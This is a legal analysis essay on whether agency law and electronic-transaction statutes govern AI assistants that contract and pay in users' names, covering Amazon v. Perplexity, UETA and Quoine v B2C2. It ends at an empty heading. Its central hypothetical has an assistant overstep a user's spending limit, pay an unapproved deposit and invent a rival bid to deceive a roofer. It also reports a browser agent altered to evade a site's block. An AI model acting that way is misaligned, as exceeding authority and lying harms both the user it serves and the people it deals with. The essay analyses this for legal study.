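# Agency law and AI agents that act in a user's name

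## The law of agency and the assistants that act through a user's accounts

The law of agency governs dealings in which one person acts for another. A seller's estate agent and a company's purchasing manager both make commitments that someone else has to keep. Its rules determine when such a commitment binds the person represented, what the go-between owes each side, and who bears the loss if the go-between exceeds its authority. Judges in the United States, England and other common-law countries made most of these rules case by case, over centuries when every go-between was a human being or a firm.

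AI systems now send email, buy goods and place phone calls through their users' own accounts, and recipients often believe they are dealing with the user. It is unsettled how much of the old law of agency applies to these dealings.

### Principal, legal agent and third party

Agency usually involves three parties. The *principal* is the person someone else acts for. The *legal agent* is a person who has agreed to act for the principal, under the principal's control, with power to change the principal's legal position. The *third party* is the person or business the legal agent deals with. Stern and Greenwood, in *From Fine Print to Machine Code*, use the example of a whiskey bar whose manager is in charge of the menu and orders mocktail supplies for January. The bar is the principal, the manager is the legal agent, and the supplier is the third party. The contract is between the bar and the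 supplier. The manager made it, but she does not owe the price and has no claim to the goods.

Separate rules govern an agent's relationships with the principal and with the third party. A legal agent owes the principal fiduciary duties, which are among the strictest that private law imposes. Desai and Riedl (2026) explain in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* that the agent must put the principal's interests ahead of its own, work with the care and competence normal for agents in similar circumstances, and stay within the authority that the principal gave. An agent who has authority and names the principal usually owes the third party nothing, but an agent who claimed authority that did not exist generally has to compensate the third party for its loss. A supplier who loses money on a deal with a bar's manager can therefore normally sue the bar if the manager had power to commit it, and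 otherwise the manager.

American lawyers usually take their definition of agency from the *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006) ("the Restatement"). The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, practising lawyers and law professors, writes Restatements to organize and summarize what state courts have decided. Judges often cite this one, but no legislature enacted it and state courts may depart from it. Its first section, which Desai and Riedl quote, requires consent on both sides. The principal shows the agent that it is to act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control, and the agent agrees. Agency usually requires no written document or fee. The principal must keep control throughout the relationship, including the right to give new instructions, judge the work and end the arrangement.

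The law lets one person bind another partly for practical reasons. A business owner cannot attend every sale, and a corporation can sign documents only through a human. If only the owner's personal word counted, a supplier would have to check every order with the owner, an expense that many orders would not justify. The rule is also arguably fair, since the principal chose the agent, can instruct the agent and takes the profit. But a stranger cannot bind someone merely by claiming to speak for them, and most of agency law concerns when one person's acts bind another.

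Whether an agent's act binds the principal depends on *authority*. *Actual authority* rests on what the principal told or signalled to the agent, including what the agent reasonably infers from it. If the owner tells the manager to run the menu, she can infer that she may order ingredients. *Apparent authority* rests on a third party's reasonable belief that the agent has authority, if that belief is traceable to the principal's own words or conduct. Stern and Greenwood's example, in which the manager tells a distributor that she may sign for new products, is a little loose. Under the Restatement, her own assurance would not be enough. The distributor would have to point to something the owner did, such as putting her in the manager's job. Even if the agent had no authority at the time, the principal may approve the act afterwards, which is called *ratification*.

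Computer scientists use the word "agent" differently from lawyers. Desai, a professor of business law, and Riedl, a computer scientist, start from the standard textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, which defines a rational agent as anything that selects the action it can expect to score best on some performance measure, given what it has perceived and what it already knows. By this definition, a chess program is an agent. The definition does not require consent or a third party, and Desai and Riedl point out that the duty of loyalty has no counterpart in current computer science.

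In this section, an *assistant* is an AI system that carries out tasks for a user and deals with other people or their systems, and a *provider* is the company that builds or runs it. Whether an assistant can be a legal agent is disputed. Some statutes avoid the question through *attribution*, a rule that treats an act done by software as the act of the person who used it, even if there is no agency relationship.

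### What assistants do in a user's name

OpenAI launched its assistants, called Dots, in September 2026 as a feature of its $100-a-month plan, and on 2 December opened them to subscribers who pay $20. According to Forlini's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026), Dots can browse the web, send email and make purchases without waiting for a prompt, depending on which accounts and services the user has connected. OpenAI's *dots のご紹介* (2026), the Japanese version of the launch announcement, states that Dots can connect to more than 4,000 apps, and that each Dot has its own computer in the cloud and can work around the clock.

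One use that OpenAI advertises in *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* is an ordinary refund request. A television that the user bought a few weeks ago goes on sale for $300 less. The Dot detects the price drop, checks the shop's price-match policy and, once the user approves, starts the request. The shop then has a claim from a customer who may not have written any of it.

Meta released its rival product, Muse, in the United States on 8 September 2026 and advertised bargaining from the start. In a blog post quoted in ABC News' *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (2026), the company promised that Muse could "open a browser, fill out forms, and negotiate on their behalf". *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent* (Constantin, 2026) reports that it also reads the user's email and pays with the user's card. CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy*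 (2026) reports that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada set up accounts within a month and a half. The number of accounts doesn't show how many users have let Muse spend money or negotiate for them.

Other companies offer similar services. In CBS News' *How people are using AI agents to handle annoying tasks*, a San Francisco executive coach says that Fo, an assistant from the platform Wajo, handles her returns to Poshmark and Etsy, which got her $250 back. She says it also booked an appointment with her electric company. Some assistants can also make phone calls. Google announced on 17 November 2026 that its Gemini assistant can call businesses. *Your Next Caller Might Be an AI on Hold. Don't Hang Up* (Rosenberg, 2026), a Chicago consultant's advice to shop owners, describes Gemini waiting on hold and booking an appointment.

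Providers have built controls into these assistants. Constantin writes that in Muse, a separate system called Sentinel sits between the assistant and the internet. It distinguishes permission to read from permission to write, puts time limits on permissions, lets low-risk tasks through and asks the user before anything consequential. Meta also says that Muse cannot see the user's passwords or card details and that every action leaves an audit trail. These controls protect the user, and the audit trail could be useful evidence in a dispute, but the recipient of a message cannot learn from these controls alone who or what is writing.

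### Ana's roof

Suppose a homeowner, Ana, has given her assistant access to her email account and payment card. She tells it to find a roofer and stay under $8,000. The assistant exchanges messages with Ben, who runs a small roofing business, and agrees to a price of $9,400. During the negotiation, it falsely tells him that a rival has bid $8,500. It also pays him a $2,000 deposit from Ana's card.

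Ana approved none of this in advance and has had no direct contact with Ben. The example assumes either that the product has no check requiring it to ask her before consequential steps, such as agreeing to the price or paying the deposit, or that the check failed. The deposit alone is well within her limit, but the contract exceeds it by at least $1,400.

How the assistant presents itself to Ben may matter a good deal, and there are four versions of the story:

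- (A) It signs its messages as Ana.
- (B) It says that it is Ana's AI assistant.
- (C) It says that it is an AI assistant acting for a client, whom it does not name.
- (D) It signs as "Sam Reed", a human being who does not exist, and never mentions Ana.

Versions C and D work only if the assistant writes from an address that does not contain Ana's name, the payment reaches Ben without the name on the card, and Ben has not yet looked up who owns the house. A real roofer would probably learn Ana's name soon after he arrived, but the test is what he knows when he agrees to the job.

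| Version | Whom Ben takes to be writing | Whom Ben takes to be his customer | Does he know Ana's name? | Does he know that an AI is writing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Ana | Ana | Yes | No |
| B | Ana's AI assistant | Ana | Yes | Yes |
| C | An AI assistant | Somebody whose name he does not have | No | Yes |
| D | Sam Reed | Sam Reed | No | No |

In all four versions Ben is ignorant of two further things: the $8,000 limit and the fact that the rival bid is an invention.

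The last two columns vary independently. Ben can know who his customer is but not that software is writing to him, as in A, or know that he is dealing with software but not whose it is, as in C. Agency law has long had rules for hidden customers, whether the third party knows that the agent represents someone but not whom (an unidentified principal) or does not know that the agent represents anyone (an undisclosed principal). Version A involves a different kind of concealment, *undisclosed AI involvement*, in which the third party knows who the customer is but not that software is writing in the customer's name. Legislatures have begun to address hidden software through *bot-disclosure statutes*, which require an automated system, or whoever runs or makes it, to disclose that it is not human.

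A case close to version A, with the AI acting for the business, has already led to a lawsuit. Landymore (2026), in *Landlord's AI Makes Rent Deal With Woman*, retells a report by the North Carolina broadcaster WRAL about a tenant, Laura Mack, who owed $4,000 in rent. Emails signed in the name of her apartment complex asked what date would suit her and accepted 30 November. Days later she received an eviction notice. By her account, the leasing office then told her that its AI system had written the emails and had granted the extension by mistake. The complex had told residents in December 2025 that an AI system could handle questions about rent. The system's messages are normally labeled, but the ones Mack received were not. One of them expressed sympathy about a hole in her bathroom ceiling, and she thought the writer was someone in the office. She has gone to court to try to reverse the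 eviction.

State senator Jim Burgin, who has proposed a disclosure law, said of her case that notification and liability are separate issues. They should also be kept separate in the case of Ana's roof, and liability involves two questions of its own, whether there is a contract and who bears the loss.

Ana might be bound to pay Ben the full $9,400, bound to some lesser commitment, or not bound at all, and the answer might depend on whose name is at the bottom of the email.

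Ana and Ben could both lose money if the deal falls apart. Ben has $2,000 of Ana's money, and he may have ordered shingles or turned down another job. He also settled on his price after reading a false statement about a competitor. If a human go-between had done all this, Ben could have sought compensation from that person as well as from Ana. An assistant has no money of its own, so Ana, the provider and Ben are left to bear the loss.

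Before he agreed, should Ben have known that an AI was writing to him, whose money it was spending, or how much it was allowed to spend?

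## Whether software can be an agent in law

If Ana had hired a person to find a roofer, a court deciding whether she owes Ben $9,400 would start with that person's authority to act for her. The rules on authority apply only to legal agents, so for an AI assistant the court would first have to decide whether software can be a legal agent. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) describes an apparent consensus that it cannot, but lists several scholars who disagree.

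### The Restatement's definition, element by element

Under section 1.01 of the Restatement, an assistant could be Ana's legal agent only if both were persons, both assented, and the assistant acted on Ana's behalf, was subject to her control, and owed her a fiduciary duty.

In law, a person is a human being or an entity, such as a corporation, that can hold rights and owe obligations. An AI assistant is neither. According to comment e to section 1.04, the Restatement's definitions section, a computer program "is not capable of acting as a principal or an agent" (quoted in Kolt). The next sentence of the comment describes programs as instrumentalities, or tools, of the people who use them, but qualifies this description with the words "at present".

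Kolt takes those two words to suggest that technological advances could lead to a different rule. He also points out that the Restatement cites only one article in support, Joseph Sommer's *Against Cyberlaw* (2000), and omits earlier work that took the opposite view. In 1997, for example, John Fischer argued that the law should treat a computer like a human agent when someone uses it in the same way. Even so, the comment follows from the definition.

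Assent is less clear-cut. Ana shows hers by giving the instruction, but a legal agent consents to take on duties, and an assistant cannot owe any. In an article whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *McCullagh on Silicon Agents* (2026), the Australian legal scholar Adrian McCullagh argues that because AI systems lack legal personality, they cannot give legal assent, take on fiduciary obligations, hold property or bear responsibility. The assistant may well reply that it will find Ana a roofer, and if a legislature gave assistants legal personality, that typed reply might be enough, since contract law usually judges assent by outward signs, not private thoughts.

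In the ordinary sense, the assistant acts on Ana's behalf, since the roof is hers. But Desai and Riedl distinguish an agent in computer science, which is an instrument that increases what its user can do, from a legal agent, which extends the principal's legal personality. Ana's assistant increases what she can do, but whether it also extends her legal personality is the point in dispute, so this element cannot settle it.

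Control is probably the element of agency that the assistant most clearly meets. Ana can give it new instructions, read its messages and disconnect it from her email, and it cannot resign. Kolt is less confident about control in practice, because a user may be unable to monitor a system that works very fast or takes surprising actions, and the threat of a penalty may not change what it does. But the definition requires only a right of control, and human agents disobey too. A harder problem is that the provider also shapes what the assistant does, which raises the separate question of whether the provider is Ana's legal agent.

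Engineers can try to build an assistant that puts its user's interests first, but a fiduciary duty also requires someone who answers for a breach. Desai and Riedl explain that a human agent who breaches these duties may have to return money and may even owe punitive damages. Mik (2026) argues in *A Warning on Agentic AI* that an agent must have its own assets because agents are liable for losses they cause. This goes a little far, since a penniless person can be a legal agent, but an injured party could sue that person and collect once they found work.

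On this analysis, an AI assistant nearly meets the requirements that an agent act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control. It fails the others largely because it is not a person.

### Would legal personality help?

Like software, a corporation is not human, yet it can be a legal agent. Mik answers that legal capacity comes from a legislature's decision, not from computing power or from passing the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation. A legislature could therefore make assistants legal persons.

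Samir Chopra and Laurence White, the best-known advocates of treating artificial agents as legal agents, challenge the Restatement's position in *A Legal Theory for Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2011). According to Kolt, they suggest that the law could treat such systems as "constructive agents" even though they do not meet the formal definition of an agent. Kolt also cites the book for the idea that the case for applying agency law gets stronger as a system becomes more autonomous. Desai and Riedl cite it for the conclusion that the law will eventually need to accept legal personhood for artificial agents.

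In an abstract reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI*, Shruti Rajagopalan argues that legal personhood is neither necessary nor sufficient. Nonhuman legal persons, including corporations, Hindu idols and rivers, have existed for two thousand years, but they have always acted through human officeholders whom a court could find, question and replace. Agentic AI reverses this arrangement because the software acts but has no legal status, and sometimes nobody can identify a responsible human. Bare personhood, she writes, would supply "a caption without a representative, assets, or a mechanism for cessation", where the caption is the name at the top of a lawsuit. Ben could sue Ana's assistant by name and win, but he would collect nothing because the assistant would have no assets.

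Personhood might even make Ben's position worse, by letting the people behind the software shift blame to it. Desai and Riedl warn that personhood could bring liability shields, and they point to a company that tried to claim one without any statute. Air Canada's chatbot had wrongly told a customer that a discount was available. When the customer brought a claim, the airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which would have left the customer to seek a remedy from the software. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected the argument in 2024.

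A legislature could avoid this by requiring each assistant to carry insurance or hold a fund. But Ben's protection would then come from the insurance, which a legislature could require users or providers to buy without making anything a legal person. Rajagopalan's own proposal is similar. It borrows from the rules for ships, aircraft and driverless cars, and includes registration, financial responsibility and a power to suspend the activity.

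### Borrowing from agency law

Even if no assistant is a legal agent, courts and engineers might still learn something from agency law. Scholars disagree about how much.

Deborah DeMott, who was the Restatement's sole Reporter (lead drafter), is cautious about borrowing from agency law for AI. In her article *When Agentic AI Met the Common Law of Agency* (2026), which Mik reviews, she classifies agentic AI as an instrument that a developer makes and a user puts to work. In her view it is neither party's legal agent. She warns that using selected parts of agency law as an analogy for "AI agents" may detach its terms from the detailed rules that give them meaning. She accepts that some parts could be useful, particularly apparent authority.

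Older objections support the same conclusion. Kolt quotes Anthony Bellia, who wrote in 2001 that if the law deemed bots to be agents with actual authority, the resulting relationship would be "unrecognizable as one of principal-agent". Shawn Bayern objected on more practical grounds in 2021, arguing that agency law needlessly complicates the response to unexpected behavior by algorithms and adds new ambiguities that it is poorly equipped to resolve. Bellia's objection might weaken as assistants come to behave more like human go-betweens, but Bayern's would still apply because it concerns whether the rules are useful.

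Kolt uses agency law as an "analytic lens" and says he does not directly examine whether it applies. He combines it with the economic theory of principal-agent problems, which arise when you delegate work to someone who may know more than you do or want something different. In one of his examples, a user tells an AI agent to make $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months, starting with $100,000. The instruction leaves open whether the system may use any platform, whether it must report back or ask before taking a risk, and whether it may hand part of the job to another system. People who hire human agents face the same questions, but Kolt argues that the usual remedies may fail with software, which a fine or a loss of reputation may not deter. He proposes new technical and legal infrastructure instead, including better ways to observe what these systems do and rules for dividing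 liability among those who build, operate and use them.

Desai and Riedl also use agency law by analogy, but to guide engineering. They treat it as "a specification of harms to avoid and goals to meet", like a programmer's list of requirements. One of their main tools is the API, an interface through which one program receives requests from another and can limit which ones it accepts. Ana's payment service, for example, could refuse any commitment above $8,000 that the assistant tried to make. They also want developers to train AI systems to respect the duty of loyalty and avoid conflicts of interest.

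They criticize Kolt for concentrating on harm to principals and neglecting third parties. The criticism seems fair, because agency law exists partly to protect people in Ben's position. Their own approach has a different gap. A working spending limit would have prevented the dispute over Ana's roof, but once the assistant has agreed to $9,400, a court still needs a legal rule to decide who pays.

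### The tool argument

DeMott's description of the assistant as an instrument suggests such a rule, which is that Ana answers for what she uses. The argument for it has four steps:

1. Only a person can be a legal agent.
2. An assistant is not a person, however capable it is.
3. When a person uses something that is not a person to get a job done, it is that person's tool.
4. What people do with their tools is their own act.

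It follows that Ana herself agreed to pay Ben $9,400, just as if she had typed the messages.

The usual reply is that a tool does not exercise discretion, whereas Ana's assistant chose Ben, settled the price and made up a rival bid. Kolt accepts that earlier generative AI worked as a tool, because people gave it narrow tasks and largely stayed in control, but he writes that AI agents are "not mere tools, but actors". He also quotes Matthew Scherer, who pointed out in 2018 that agency law already expects agents to use judgment, and sometimes to act directly against the principal's instructions. On this view, the law already has well-developed rules for a go-between with a goal and some latitude, and it would be odd to ignore them.

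According to Mik, DeMott regards software's capacity to operate independently as legally irrelevant. This seems right on the narrow question of who can be a legal agent. A horse chooses its own path around a puddle, but that discretion does not make it a person, so it cannot be the rider's legal agent.

A tool's discretion weakens the claim that whatever people do with it is their own act. If a horse bolts and tramples a neighbor's fence, the rider may have to pay for the fence, but she did not decide to trample it. A contract usually depends on what someone agreed to, or reasonably appeared to agree to. Calling the assistant a tool means that Ben should look to Ana, but it does not establish that she promised him $9,400 after telling the assistant to stay under $8,000. A court needs a further rule to reach that conclusion, such as the attribution rules in some statutes on electronic contracts.

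The law could account for software's discretion without making it a person by sorting cases according to how the user and the system worked together. *Acting with AI* (2026), a paper on tort law, the law of compensation for wrongful harm, distinguishes pure tool use from collaborative planning and from "autonomous drift". Ordinary rules on defective products and warnings would continue to govern pure tool use. For collaborative planning, the framework draws on the control test for independent contractors. The paper starts from the problem that the user may not have fully chosen a harmful course of action and the developer may not have specifically foreseen it. Ana, for example, chose the task and the limit, but not the price or the lie. The framework concerns harm, so it does not settle whether there is a contract, but it shows that "tool" may be too coarse a label for everything an assistant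 does in a single job.

### *Amazon v. Perplexity*

A federal appeals court adopted part of the tool argument in August 2026, in a dispute about online shopping. Perplexity, an AI company, makes a web browser called Comet with a built-in assistant. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray, when a user asks the assistant to find a product on Amazon, it takes screenshots of the user's browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for navigating the site. Only the user's browser communicates directly with Amazon.

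Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that its AI products were not allowed to use the store. A browser identifies itself to a website with a line of text called a user-agent string, and Perplexity declined to use one that would have let Amazon recognize and block the assistant. According to the complaint, as PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace* reports, Amazon put up a technical barrier on 19 August 2025, and within 24 hours Perplexity released a version of Comet that evaded it. Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal anti-hacking statute, and a similar California law.

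On 9 March 2026 the district court granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order while the case continues. The order barred Perplexity from using AI agents to enter Amazon's protected systems, or from using customers' accounts for that purpose, and required it to destroy data it had obtained in this way, according to eWeek's *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access*. On 17 March, the day the order was due to take effect, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, suspended it during the appeal, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

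Perplexity argued that only its users had accessed Amazon's servers. At the hearing, Judge Eric Tung suggested another view, in which the user gives Perplexity a key and Perplexity goes in. "Much of this case turns on the proper analogy," he said, according to a Reuters report carried by Stockopedia.

The panel ruled for Perplexity on 4 August. To win under the CFAA, Amazon had to prove, among other things, that Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer without authorization or beyond its authorization. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the panel took "access" to mean "entering a computer system itself". The statute applies to "whoever" does this, and the panel read "whoever" to mean a person. McCarthy's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026) quotes the panel's conclusion that the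 assistant is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". Perplexity's servers had not communicated directly with Amazon either, so the panel concluded that the user had accessed the site with the assistant's help. It therefore found that Amazon was unlikely to win and vacated the injunction. It reached the same result under the California law.

An earlier Ninth Circuit decision, *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, supported Amazon. It held another company liable under the CFAA for causing messages to be sent on Facebook. According to Ropes & Gray, the panel distinguished that case because the earlier court had focused on authorization and assumed access. The panel also worried that Amazon's interpretation could make people criminals merely for using an AI browser. It invoked the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve doubts about a criminal statute in the defendant's favor.

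This concern for users fits a little awkwardly with the holding, because if the user accesses the site, the user is also the obvious person for Amazon to sue. Eric Goldman, a law professor whose comments follow McCarthy's article, asks what the decision means for Perplexity's users. The panel observed in a footnote that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service for users.

The panel kept its decision narrow. It wrote that it was not establishing "a new legal regime governing agentic AI", and it left open whether Perplexity might be liable for the assistant's actions in other contexts, including tort. The law firm ZwillGen notes that the panel also did not rule out that a developer could have enough control over an AI agent to be the one accessing a site. The location of the software may matter too. JOLT Digest notes that AI agents increasingly run on providers' servers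 and virtual computers. If one of OpenAI's Dots contacts a shop directly from its cloud computer, the panel's reasoning may not protect OpenAI.

The case gives the tool argument limited support. The panel was interpreting one word in an anti-hacking statute, not the law of agency. It was also choosing between a user and a provider in a case about shopping that users had requested. It did not have to decide whether a user is responsible when an assistant disregards a spending limit.

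Amazon asked for a rehearing in August. According to MLex (2026), Amazon argued that the panel had failed to defer to the district court's findings of fact and had refused to apply a precedent. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court denied the request on 10 September.

Eleven days later, Amazon filed an amended complaint. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, reports that the complaint accuses Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted. This could matter because the ruling depended on what those servers did. Amazon had also begun to block Meta's Muse the evening before. Muse users saw a notice saying that "continued access by an unauthorized AI agent violates Amazon's Conditions of Use" and that customers had agreed to those conditions.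 Constantin observes that both moves rely on contract law, not hacking law. This makes sense after the August decision, because if the customer is the visitor, Amazon can hold the customer to its rules for visitors.

### What the label changes for Ana and Ben

If Ana's assistant is a tool, Ben does not need to prove that it had authority, because tools have none. Mik argues that apparent authority may be redundant on this view, since the user of a tool is liable anyway. Ana could still dispute whether she made a contract at $9,400, but she could not argue that an agent had exceeded its authority.

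If the assistant is a legal agent, the $8,000 limit would give the user a possible defense, unless Ben could show apparent authority or ratification. That defense gets stronger the further the assistant departs from its instructions. Simon Chesterman, in a 2021 book that Kolt quotes, argues that agency therefore stops being useful just where AI systems become most autonomous.

Agency law also generally treats a principal as knowing the facts that her agent knows, if they are material to the agent's duties. Suppose Ben wrote during the negotiation that his price did not include replacing rotten boards, and Ana never read the message. If the assistant were her legal agent, she would probably be treated as having known this. DeMott suggests that applying this rule to AI could "simplify litigation", but Mik is wary, because users might then be treated as knowing everything that their software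 had processed or could have inferred. The rule would not apply if the assistant were classed as a tool, though a court might still hold Ana to a message that arrived in her own inbox.

If Ana were not bound by the contract because her agent had exceeded its authority, Ben could normally claim compensation from a human agent, but not from an AI assistant. With an assistant, he would have to recover his loss from its provider or bear it himself.

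## Statutes that attribute an electronic agent's acts to its user

Calling Ana's assistant a tool doesn't settle whether she agreed to pay Ben $9,400. A legislature can settle this without agency law by treating the software's messages as the user's own. American statutes have done so since about 2000, when a typical program reordered stock for a warehouse. They plainly allow an assistant to make a contract for Ana, but they are much less clear about a contract she had told it not to make.

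### The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act

The National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws wrote the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (UETA, 1999) as a model statute for states to enact. According to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, the District of Columbia and every state except New York have adopted it. Its drafters wanted to remove obstacles to electronic business, such as rules that required paper, and otherwise left contract law unchanged. The Act applies only when both sides have agreed to deal electronically, but a court can infer this agreement from the circumstances. Ben's willingness to negotiate by email would probably be enough.

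Section 2 defines an "electronic agent" as a program or other automated means that a person uses "independently to initiate an action or respond to electronic records", without review or action by an individual. Ana's assistant fits this definition. Despite the name, an electronic agent is not a legal agent. The official comment describes it as a tool, and the person who uses a tool is generally responsible for the results because the tool "has no independent volition of its own". The drafters thought that AI might one day allow programs to act "autonomously, and not just automatically". They left courts free to interpret the definition accordingly, but did not explain what should change.

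Section 9 attributes an electronic message or signature to a person "if it was the act of the person". The comment gives three examples, all of them purchase orders bearing the buyer's name:

- The buyer types the name.
- An employee with authority types it.
- A computer, programmed to order goods when inventory data fall within particular parameters, issues the order by itself.

All three orders are the buyer's. The other side may prove that an order is the buyer's in any way, including by showing that a security procedure such as a password worked. Even in version D, where the assistant signs as Sam Reed, Ben could use account records to trace the messages to Ana.

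After a message is attributed to a user, its legal effect under section 9(b) still depends on its context, any agreement between the parties and other law.

Section 14 deals with the objection that nobody on Ana's side intended this particular contract. It provides that an electronic agent can form a contract with another electronic agent or with an individual such as Ben. States have copied it closely, as in the Massachusetts General Court's *Automated transactions; contracts*. According to the drafters' comment, a lack of human intent does not prevent a contract, because "the requisite intention flows from the programing and use of the machine".

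Ana might argue that section 14 does not cover her case, but this probably would not help her much. The section applies to "automated transactions", in which no individual reviews one or both sides' acts "in the ordinary course". If her assistant normally asks for approval and the check failed, a human ordinarily does review its deals. However, section 9 has no such condition, and a court could still find a contract under ordinary law.

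### Who can undo a mistake

Section 10 of UETA lets an individual cancel the effect of an error made while dealing with someone else's electronic agent, if that agent gave no opportunity to prevent or correct it. Suppose Ben types $4,900 when he means $9,400, and the assistant accepts within a second. Ben can withdraw if he promptly reports the error, takes reasonable steps to return what he received and has not benefited from it. The parties cannot waive this rule, which gives anyone who deploys such software a reason to add a confirmation step.

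Ana has no equivalent right. Under the comment, a mistake by the electronic agent itself is a "system error", governed by the general law of mistake unless the parties had agreed on a security procedure that would have caught it. Ana could more plausibly rely on another comment, in which a buyer orders 100 widgets, the buyer's own system changes the order to 1,000, and the drafters treat this as a "change" that section 10 covers. Her case differs because she never sent Ben a figure that her software could garble, but left the price to the assistant, within a limit. Even if a court accepted the comparison, the law of mistake would still apply because the parties had not agreed on a security procedure.

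That law rarely excuses a person from a contract when only she was mistaken. In the United States, she generally has to show that the other side caused the mistake or had reason to know of it, or that enforcing the contract would be unconscionable. She must also not have borne the risk of the mistake. Ben did not know about the $8,000 limit. He might have wondered why a customer with an $8,500 bid would pay him $9,400, but people often pay more for a roofer they prefer. A court is also unlikely to find an overrun of $1,400 unconscionable.

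### The federal condition

Congress enacted a similar rule in 2000 in the Electronic Signatures in Global and National Commerce Act (E-SIGN Act). Under section 7001(h) of title 15 of the U.S. Code, a court may not refuse to enforce a contract solely because an electronic agent helped form it, so long as the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound".

Ana's whole dispute is over that condition. The subsection contains no test of attribution, so a court has to find one in other law. The $8,000 limit may not matter if the court uses the tool argument, but it matters a great deal if the court applies the rules on a human agent's authority.

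A state that enacts the standard version of UETA can displace section 7001 within its own law. The federal rule therefore probably matters most in New York, which has not enacted UETA.

### The United Nations texts

The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) has produced two relevant texts. The first is the 2005 Electronic Communications Convention, a treaty on international contracts. Article 12 prevents a court from denying validity to a contract merely because no human reviewed what an automated system did. Like E-SIGN, it does not establish who is responsible for the software's actions.

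As of 1 September 2026, the Convention had at least 18 parties, including Singapore, Russia and the Philippines (UNCITRAL, 2026). China and South Korea have signed but not ratified it, and France, Germany, Japan and India have done neither. Even in countries that have joined, the treaty would not apply to a contract between a homeowner and a local roofer.

The second text, the *Model Law on Automated Contracting*, addresses attribution directly. UNCITRAL adopted it in July 2024, and in December 2024 the UN General Assembly recommended that all states consider it. A model law has no force until a legislature enacts it. The Commonwealth has written a Model Law on Digital Trade to help its members adopt this and other recent UNCITRAL texts, according to Slaw's *Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade*.

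Article 7 applies any attribution procedure the parties have agreed on. If they have agreed on none, it attributes an automated system's action to "the person who uses the system for that purpose". The accompanying guide (UNCITRAL, 2025) lists factors that may identify this person, including who deployed the system, controlled its operation and benefited. The provider controls much of how Ana's assistant works, but Ana deployed it and gets the roof, so she is almost certainly the user. The Model Law does not affect any claim she may have against the provider.

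Article 7 also provides that attribution cannot be denied solely because the outcome was unexpected. This is the clearest answer in these texts to the argument that the assistant's $9,400 promise was not Ana's act. But the guide separates attribution, which identifies the person behind a message, from liability, which other rules determine.

One of those rules is article 8, on unexpected actions. It prevents the other party from relying on an automated system's action if two conditions are met:

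1. The user could not reasonably have expected the action.
2. The other party knew, or could reasonably be expected to have known, that the user did not expect it.

The parties can agree otherwise. Article 8 is also optional for legislatures, because some negotiators of the Model Law thought a special rule was unnecessary and might interfere with national contract law.

Article 8 would probably not help Ana. It is debatable whether she should have expected her assistant to exceed a limit by 17.5%, but Ben had no good reason to think that $9,400 would surprise her. If the assistant had agreed to $94,000 for the same roof, both conditions would probably be met. The rule therefore protects users from errors large enough for the other side to recognize, but not from smaller ones that look like ordinary deals.

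### *Quoine v B2C2*

In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), the Singapore Court of Appeal considered an error on a cryptocurrency exchange run by Quoine. Quoine also did about 98% of the exchange's market-making, continually offering to buy and sell so that other traders could find a match. On 13 April 2017 it changed some passwords but failed to update its market-making program, which could no longer read prices from other exchanges and stopped placing new orders for trades between ether and bitcoin.

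By 19 April few orders were left. Quoine's system wrongly flagged two traders who had borrowed ether as unable to cover their loans, and automatically bought ether for them at the best price available.

That price came from B2C2, a trading firm whose software had also run short of market data. One of its directors, Maxime Boonen, had programmed a fallback price of 10 bitcoins per ether to keep the software running if the order book emptied. The two systems made 13 trades at or just under this price, about 250 times the market rate of 0.04. B2C2 received roughly 3,092 bitcoins for ether worth about 12 bitcoins. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued for breach of contract.

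Quoine's main defense was that the two traders had made a mistake. At common law in Singapore, one side's mistake makes a contract void only if the mistake concerns a term of the contract and the other side actually knows of it. An equitable rule can apply even if the other side merely should have known of the mistake, but it also requires unconscionable conduct.

No human at B2C2 knew about the trades as they happened, so the court had to decide whose knowledge counted. The majority looked to the programmer, Boonen, and considered what he knew when he wrote the program, along with anything he or the person running it learned before the contracts formed. It asked whether he had programmed the price knowing, or having reason to know, that only a mistaken party would ever accept it, and intending to take advantage of the mistake. The majority agreed with the trial judge that he had not.

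The majority also held that the traders' mistake did not concern a term. They had wrongly assumed that the exchange would work properly, but the programs had formed the contracts as designed. The majority compared the malfunction to an outsider's lie, which does not undo a contract if the other party did not know of the lie. It dismissed the appeal on breach of contract but overturned a separate finding that Quoine had held the bitcoins on trust.

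Jonathan Mance, the fifth judge, dissented. He agreed that the common-law rule did not apply, but thought equity should allow Quoine to cancel the trades. He described computers as "outworkers, not overlords" and would have asked what an honest and reasonable trader would have thought on learning what had happened. B2C2 had seen the trades the next morning and emailed Quoine about a "major" database breakdown. Nobody had shown that a reversal would harm B2C2 or an outsider.

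Mance's test seems better suited to extreme errors. Under the majority's approach, a programmer who gives little thought to unusual conditions is less likely to have the knowledge that would undo a contract made in them. The majority could reply that these traders chose a system with no human review and did not bargain for a right to cancel. Certainty matters in a market where programs make contracts in milliseconds, and a right to reopen trades could be costly.

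### From trading programs to language models

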